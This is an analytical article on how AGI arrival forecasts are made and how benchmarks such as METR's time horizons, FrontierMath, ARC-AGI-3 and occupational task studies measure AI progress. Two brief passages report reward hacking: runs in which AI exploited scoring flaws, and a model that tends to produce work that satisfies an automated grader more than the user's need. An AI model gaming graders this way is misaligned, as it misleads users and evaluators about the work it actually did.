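AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey's precautions against a biased sample. The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers pay participants and send many reminders. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and those who did answer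 expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's forecast date earlier. The 2024 round probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws from. If those researchers also expect HLMI sooner than academics do, this too makes the published date too late.

The precautions make a large bias unlikely, but they do not make the participants good forecasters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 7.6% of the 2023 participants had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. This means that people with a cause to promote were a small minority at most, but also that most of the answers were fairly quick guesses by people whose expertise is in building AI.

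### How individual answers become one date

AI Impacts asks about HLMI in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, participants say how many years will pass before the probability of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they say how likely HLMI is by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each participant answers only one version, and their answers give three points on a curve of probability over time.

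The organisers then fit a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve that statisticians often use for waiting times, to each person's three points. The fitted curve gives a probability of HLMI by any future year. Finally, the organisers average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

This date can be earlier than the one most participants would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. The result would be the same whether the most sceptical researcher might expect it in 2080 or in 2500.

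The gamma curves also add assumptions. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the average cannot reflect the view that HLMI is impossible. If a participant gives a low probability even for 50 years ahead, the year their curve reaches 50% comes from the shape of the curve rather than from any answer they gave.

The version of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, answers to the fixed-probabilities version reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040, while answers to the fixed-years version reached it after 34 years, in about 2057. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published figure for 2023, 2047, combines the two versions.

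| Round | Participants | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give the year as 2060 but the waiting time as 37 years. Counting 37 years from 2022 gives 2059, which is the year Portfolio reports. The difference is probably due to rounding.

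The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved about 18 years earlier in the two and a half years to December 2024, a period that began shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Recruiting from more venues does not explain the shift, because the 2023 participants from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the other participants.

It is less clear what the researchers had learned that changed their forecasts. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Although forecasts for these intermediate steps barely changed, over the same 14 months the expected date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation of labour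 by 48. The researchers seem to hold their forecasts for distant dates loosely, and a general change of mood could have moved them as easily as a specific discovery.

### Two similar questions, 56 years apart

Full automation of labour should logically come no later than HLMI, but in the 2024 answers it comes 56 years later, and the gap was wider in every earlier round. AI Impacts puts the two questions to separate random groups, so differences between the groups cannot explain the gap. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in how the survey presents the questions.

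One difference is that only the HLMI question tells participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains at most a small part of the gap. Suppose researchers thought HLMI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 without such a disruption. For the risk of disruption to lower that to the 50% they gave full automation, they would have to see a nearly 40% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI by then.

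The other difference is the order of the questions. Participants asked about full automation first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. That date more or less answers the question about full automation, whereas the HLMI group is not asked to think about the hardest task.

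Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. Averaging many answers cannot remove it, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel but a framing effect pushes the whole group in the same direction. A larger survey with the same wording would only measure the distorted average more precisely.

Journalists usually quote the HLMI date alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. The pooled 50% year must fall between the separate 50% years for tasks and occupations. The paper also recommends showing the range that contains the middle half of individual respondents' curves. The narrow band around the 2023 average in the original graph shows how precisely AI Impacts measured average opinion, and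 researchers disagreed far more than its width suggests.

Researchers' estimates of past progress give some reason to put more weight on the HLMI date than on the full-automation date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, machines could reach human level in an area without being able to do every task in it more cheaply than people, and the slowest areas would take much longer than the median.

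### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts invites a new sample for each survey, so its results can change because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly in LEAP. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says that little earlier work had documented the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public.

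Panellists who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, changed their forecasts modestly, although AI advanced quickly in between. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

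The panel answered the spring questions in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that agreement comes, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

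Those years assume that the agreement happens, so the probability for each year has to be multiplied by the 80%. The experts' overall probability is then roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would reach 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

To move from the base rate of 6% to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a forecaster needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The experts presumably think recent progress in AI is such evidence. A reader who adopts their 40% and then raises it because of the same progress is counting that progress twice.

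### Asking a panel to predict its own verdict

Few forecasting questions about AGI can be settled by looking something up, so the institute lets the panel judge the outcome. This gives the question a clear answer, but panellists must then forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who is sure that AGI will exist by 2035 might still answer 2045 if they expect the sceptics to take ten years to concede.

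A recent poll suggests that sceptics could take a while to accept that AGI has arrived. The publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. If the respondents were a panel that decided by majority, more than a third of the others would have to change their minds for the panel to conclude that AGI exists.

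This style of question led the institute to misreport its own results in an earlier wave. It had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question that the panellists actually answered. The survey asked them what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. A scenario can be the best match of the three without being a good match. For example, AI in 2030 might write no great novels and still be closer to the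 rapid scenario than to the moderate one. The institute accepted this criticism and said it would correct the report.

*A major flaw* also questions whether the 23% is a probability at all, and arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5% if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 5, or 23%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, so the answer does not show how likely either thinks rapid progress is.

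The AGI question in the eighth wave is better because respondents directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability of that agreement. People are likely to agree only some time after the technology exists, so the dates are likely to be somewhat late.

### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates and can revise them at any time. The site combines their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the date by which the combined forecast puts the chance of AGI at 50%. That date can change within days of relevant news, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey. But forecasters choose to take part, and those who spend their spare time forecasting AGI may take its arrival more seriously than most people do.

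On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. For a stricter question, which also requires robotic abilities, the median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

Grace and colleagues quote a Metaculus median of 2039 from 2023 and 2031 from 2025. Both probably refer to the stricter question. If so, nearly all of the movement happened between 2023 and 2025, and by July 2026 the median date had become about a year later.

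### Laboratory leaders and the autumn of 2026

The people who build AI systems give the earliest dates. In October and November 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave 2028 or 2029 for AGI, and his colleague Shane Legg gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. Each forecast is one person's judgement rather than a pooled answer to a standard question, and its meaning depends on what that person calls AGI.

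The two dates are close together but may describe very different systems. If Legg meant his "minimal AGI", and Hassabis still used the far more demanding definition he gave in January 2026, then Hassabis expected something much harder to achieve only a year or two later than Legg did.

Prominent people in AI safety also brought their forecasts forward that autumn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, saying the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they far surpass human abilities. The most influential new evidence was a report of 5 November by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and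 estimated very roughly that AI was now developing there twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Several alarmed statements in the same few weeks are weaker evidence than they appear. Mother Jones describes the people involved as a small world, and two of the three it quotes at the start of the article are married to each other. Forecasts from people who read the same report and discuss it together are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Even within this group, most expected the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

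AI researchers in general have been less inclined to expect an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey, the median participant gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The survey predates much of the evidence that alarmed people in 2026. It also shows that somebody can expect AGI soon and still doubt that vastly superhuman AI would quickly follow.

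### How much of the spread is real disagreement

The table gives the most recent date from each group. In the Cybernews row, 46.6% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will exist within two years, and another 19.4% said three to five years, so the median answer is three to five years.

| Group | Date asked | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | HLMI is feasible, assuming no major disruption to science | 2042 |
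| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Full automation of labour is feasible | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | The stricter general AI question | October 2032 |
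| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
| Demis Hassabis | October–November 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | October–November 2026 | AGI | Better than even before 2028 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Similar people answer the two Metaculus questions on the same site at the same time, so the gap of about four years between the two medians is a rough measure of how much definitions contribute.

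In the table, AI Impacts' date for HLMI is eight years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though AI Impacts asked its participants more than a year before LEAP did. The difference in definitions cannot explain this gap. HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, so people with the same expectations about the technology would give it a later date. LEAP's wait for a majority verdict probably explains some of the gap, and the way AI Impacts averages its curves may explain more of it. If Hassabis still uses his demanding definition, he too expects a harder achievement than LEAP's, about two decades sooner, and definitions cannot explain that difference either.

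Wording has a larger effect than definitions do. In the 2023 survey, the date for HLMI moved by 17 years depending on whether AI Impacts supplied the years or the probabilities, and the answers to the two questions about automating human work are 56 years apart. These gaps appeared between random parts of the same group, so differences in knowledge can't explain them. They are a good reason not to treat a change of a few years between two surveys as meaningful unless both used the same questions.

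Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the predictions of a different group, whom it loosely describes as junior AI professionals who think that AI might have terrible consequences. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. At around the same time, AI Impacts' much broader sample produced a date of 2042. A survey of only the first group would have put the same milestone 12 years earlier. This doesn't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up work related to it, but people who work on it may also have noticed something that others have missed.

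The effect of financial interest on forecasts is the hardest to measure. Laboratory leaders see new systems before anyone else, which should make their forecasts better. They also need investors, who are more likely to fund something a few years away than something decades away. Either could explain an early forecast. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Anonymous answers from the laboratories' own researchers would help to separate knowledge from salesmanship, but AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents those researchers.

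People still disagree substantially when they answer the same question in the same survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. They all had the same definition and deadline, and none was using the answer to raise money.

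The Cybernews poll suggests one source of that disagreement. Among its respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be. People who think current methods are enough can estimate a date by extending recent trends, while those waiting for a breakthrough have no trend to extend and must rely on something closer to a base rate. Still, 66% of respondents thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have thought this while also thinking that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

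## Measuring how far current systems are from AGI

Whether AGI needs a breakthrough depends on what current AI systems can't do, and tests give mixed evidence about that. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model solved the last open problem in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. That same autumn, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

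No test gives a single trustworthy number for the distance to AGI. Each test covers only some kinds of work, so its results mean little unless the reader knows which tasks it contains, who set the human standard and how it is scored.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the most widely quoted measure, METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It is not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

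METR first times people on each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

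The AI then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. It can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. The 80% time horizon is the value of t for which the formula gives 0.8.

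*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It reaches 95% only on tasks of under four minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

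The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because a task's length only roughly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone decided the outcome, the success rate would drop suddenly at some length, and the two horizons would almost coincide.

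Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's time horizon as based on the longest task the model can complete, but the statistical method it then describes measures something else. A model with a two-hour horizon completes some eight-hour tasks and fails some ten-minute ones.

### Why the longest horizons are the least reliable

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. The best models were soon solving some of the hardest tasks in the larger set too.

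Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the lower limit, the model would be slightly worse than its best predecessor, and at the upper limit it would be about ten times better. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

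*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a new set of tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

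The longer tasks deal with the shortage of failures, but the horizons still depend on estimates of how long people need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in those estimates would change METR's published horizons. If METR's human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours. METR also ignores attempts in which people failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Each of these changes altered the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%, so METR's chart is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how far it has come.

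Equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

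### What a horizon leaves out

A one-week horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. METR gives three reasons. The human completion times it measures come from people new to the project, who take longer than professionals working on familiar code. Nearly all of its original tasks involve software, and horizons for other economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

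Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks rarely punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can complete a week of unfamiliar programming is much closer to doing a programmer's job than one that can complete only four minutes of it. But the horizon doesn't measure how much of the remaining work lies outside the test. Measuring that requires results from tasks chosen without regard to whether a computer could score them.

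### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June, after finding errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different sets, but the correction can't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

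Models have also moved on to problems nobody had solved. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check makes a faulty step very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. If the proof holds, AI has surpassed most professional mathematicians in at least part of their work.

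Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the attempts automatically, as it often can in mathematics and programming, and is much harder when success is vague or takes months to judge. A perfect score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a company's strategy or comfort a patient.

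ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that let it use context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context is the material a model can work with at one time, such as its instructions and its record of earlier moves. That record grows over a long game, and the software has to select what to keep, shorten or discard.

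The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score is better evidence of what a complete system can do, because anyone using Astra for real work would also be using a harness, the software built around the model. If one company reports 62.7% and another reports 99.9%, the difference could come from their harnesses. Neither score is a definitive measure of Astra's intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that either result made Astra an AGI.

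### Thousands of ordinary tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on a much wider range of jobs. They began with the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which removed purely physical work. That left more than 6,000 kinds of task, most of which take people between one and ten hours.

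Forty-one models produced answers, and people with experience of the relevant job rated each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better.

| Standard, without human edits | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| At least the minimum standard | 60% |
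| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% |

These averages include small and old models. On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025. Results varied by occupation, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the tests covered only the written parts of the job.

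Mertens and colleagues found that success fell very slowly as tasks got longer. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, so most failures in their test had little to do with length. By contrast, METR's curve for GPT-5 drops from 80% to about 38% when the task goes from 25 minutes to 250. A time horizon isn't a useful summary of a curve as flat as Mertens's. The formula for that curve implies that the same models have a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds, which is shorter than any recognisable work task.

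The study has weaknesses that could make AI look better than it is. The raters judged text that nobody had to rely on afterwards, so they could have missed errors that would only show up in use. The tasks were also separate exercises, while a real job includes noticing what needs doing and fitting it around other work. However, the study could also understate what current AI can do, because the newest models it tested are more than a year old.

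### Research inside an AI company

OpenAI has measured its agents on work that its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Results vary widely between kinds of work, which can't be seen from the averages. Some of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study.

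| Research work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so a rising success rate partly reflects their choices. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to avoid giving them hopeless tasks, and understates it if researchers have begun giving them harder ones.

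Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart and general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam argues that forecasters who rely on the chart have greatly overestimated what AI can do in practice.

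At 50% success, METR's and OpenAI's results disagree less than they appear to. METR's times come from people unfamiliar with the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the exact field might be up to ten times faster. A METR horizon of 40 hours could then correspond to about four hours for one of OpenAI's own researchers. That is fairly close to OpenAI's results, in which agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. At 80% success, the same correction still leaves at least a threefold gap. The chart therefore seems to overstate AI's reliability in real work more than it overstates the hardest work AI can sometimes do.

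### Open-ended research

Completing a research task is different from deciding what is worth researching. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not copy answers seen in training. However, two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since.

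METR's November update also includes work that requires judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments and designing new tests of AI. Models scored the arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the models' test designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

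The models had nevertheless improved. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. Faisal also reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The safest interpretation is that AI was still worse than METR's staff at this work in late 2026, but no longer hopeless at it.

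OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division. They say people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in the early stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. They also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. These are opinions, and the researchers are comparing AI with themselves. One of them doubted that the advantage would last.

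### Scoring the distance directly

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a single score to replace this collection of tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The score covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is tested separately and worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

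| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

As the table shows, GPT-5's gains were uneven. Most came in abilities that developers already knew how to improve, and it made no progress in storing memories. Its score of 57% therefore does not mean that it had covered 57% of the distance to AGI, and the rise from 27% to 57% is not a sound basis for predicting when a system will reach 100%.

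The total also lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another, but a worker who remembered nothing from one day to the next couldn't hold most jobs, however much they knew. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia.

A geometric mean would give a very different answer. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero overall because they scored zero on long-term memory. That is as misleading as the 57, because both models were useful without long-term memory. No method of averaging suits every purpose, so the ten separate scores are more informative than their total.

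### The abilities most often named as missing

The zero for storing memories reflects how these systems work. A language model learns during training, and after that its internal settings usually stay fixed. It can use what a person tells it in a conversation, but the information doesn't become part of the model. A human employee gradually learns a company's habits, customers and past mistakes, and this knowledge is much of what makes experienced workers valuable. An AI that starts every task without it is like a new hire, which is the comparison METR makes for its agents.

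Software can partly make up for this by saving notes and retrieving them later, or by shortening a long record so that the important parts fit in the model's context. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that better context management can make a very large difference within one task, so the gap in memory is narrowing for single tasks. The scores don't show that a model can learn a job over several months, which would involve acquiring new skills as well as looking up old facts. The evidence for that kind of lasting learning is much weaker.

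Reliability is improving, but from a low level. METR finds that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate on their tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a model that fails 30% of the time would still fail about 15% of the time more than two years later. That might be acceptable for work where someone checks every answer, but not for unsupervised work such as accounting.

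Some failures come from misunderstanding the request rather than from a lack of skill. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. It also tends to produce work that would score well with an automated grader, whether or not it meets the user's need. This is one reviewer's judgement of a newly released model, but it fits the other tests, in which AI does best when someone has already defined success precisely.

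These measurements include almost no physical work. Mertens and colleagues excluded it, and METR's main tasks are done entirely on a computer. METR's study of other domains did include self-driving cars, but the data it used were often less robust than METR's own. Forecasters can infer little from progress in mathematics or programming about when a robot will be able to repair a roof or care for a frail patient, so they need separate evidence if their definition of AGI includes such work.

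### Which definitions current systems approach

Weakly general AI is the closest to being achieved. Its mathematics requirement is far below what models now achieve, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they can learn unfamiliar games, though they would still have to be tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But Metaculus' question was still open in July 2026. A single system has to pass all four of its tests, and companies have little commercial reason to arrange that.

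Current systems may also be close to passing the first half of Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI, a suite of typical human tasks. They would probably fail the second half, in which testers spend months looking for weak points. An obvious first check would be whether a system can remember last week's work without special software.

Current systems are much further from meeting LEAP's definition, which requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, only 27% of answers were better than an average worker's. The best models of late 2026 would certainly do better, but they would have to outperform top professionals in every one of these occupations, including law, where fewer than half of the answers in the study met the minimum standard.

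Current systems also fall well short of the standard of a superhuman AI researcher, since OpenAI's agents still fail most tasks of four to eight hours and people still supply most of the main ideas. AI can speed up research long before it meets this standard. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic when METR found that progress there had sped up.

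AI systems are furthest from HLMI and full automation of labour, because both include physical work and require machines to be better and cheaper than people. They also don't meet Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires both creative genius and physical skill. If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be evidence of progress towards creative genius, but not towards physical skill.

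## Projecting current trends to an arrival date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability, estimates how fast it is growing, and decides what level would count as reaching the milestone. The remaining arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the disagreement is about these three inputs.

### A worked extrapolation

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure because it has grown roughly exponentially, which means that each doubling takes about the same time as the last. If h is the current horizon, L is the required horizon and d is the doubling time, then:

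wait = d × log₂(L / h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from h to L. Suppose the current horizon h is 16 hours at 50% success, about the longest that METR could measure reliably in May 2026, and the milestone requires a horizon L of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. L is then 125 times h, so reaching it takes about seven doublings.

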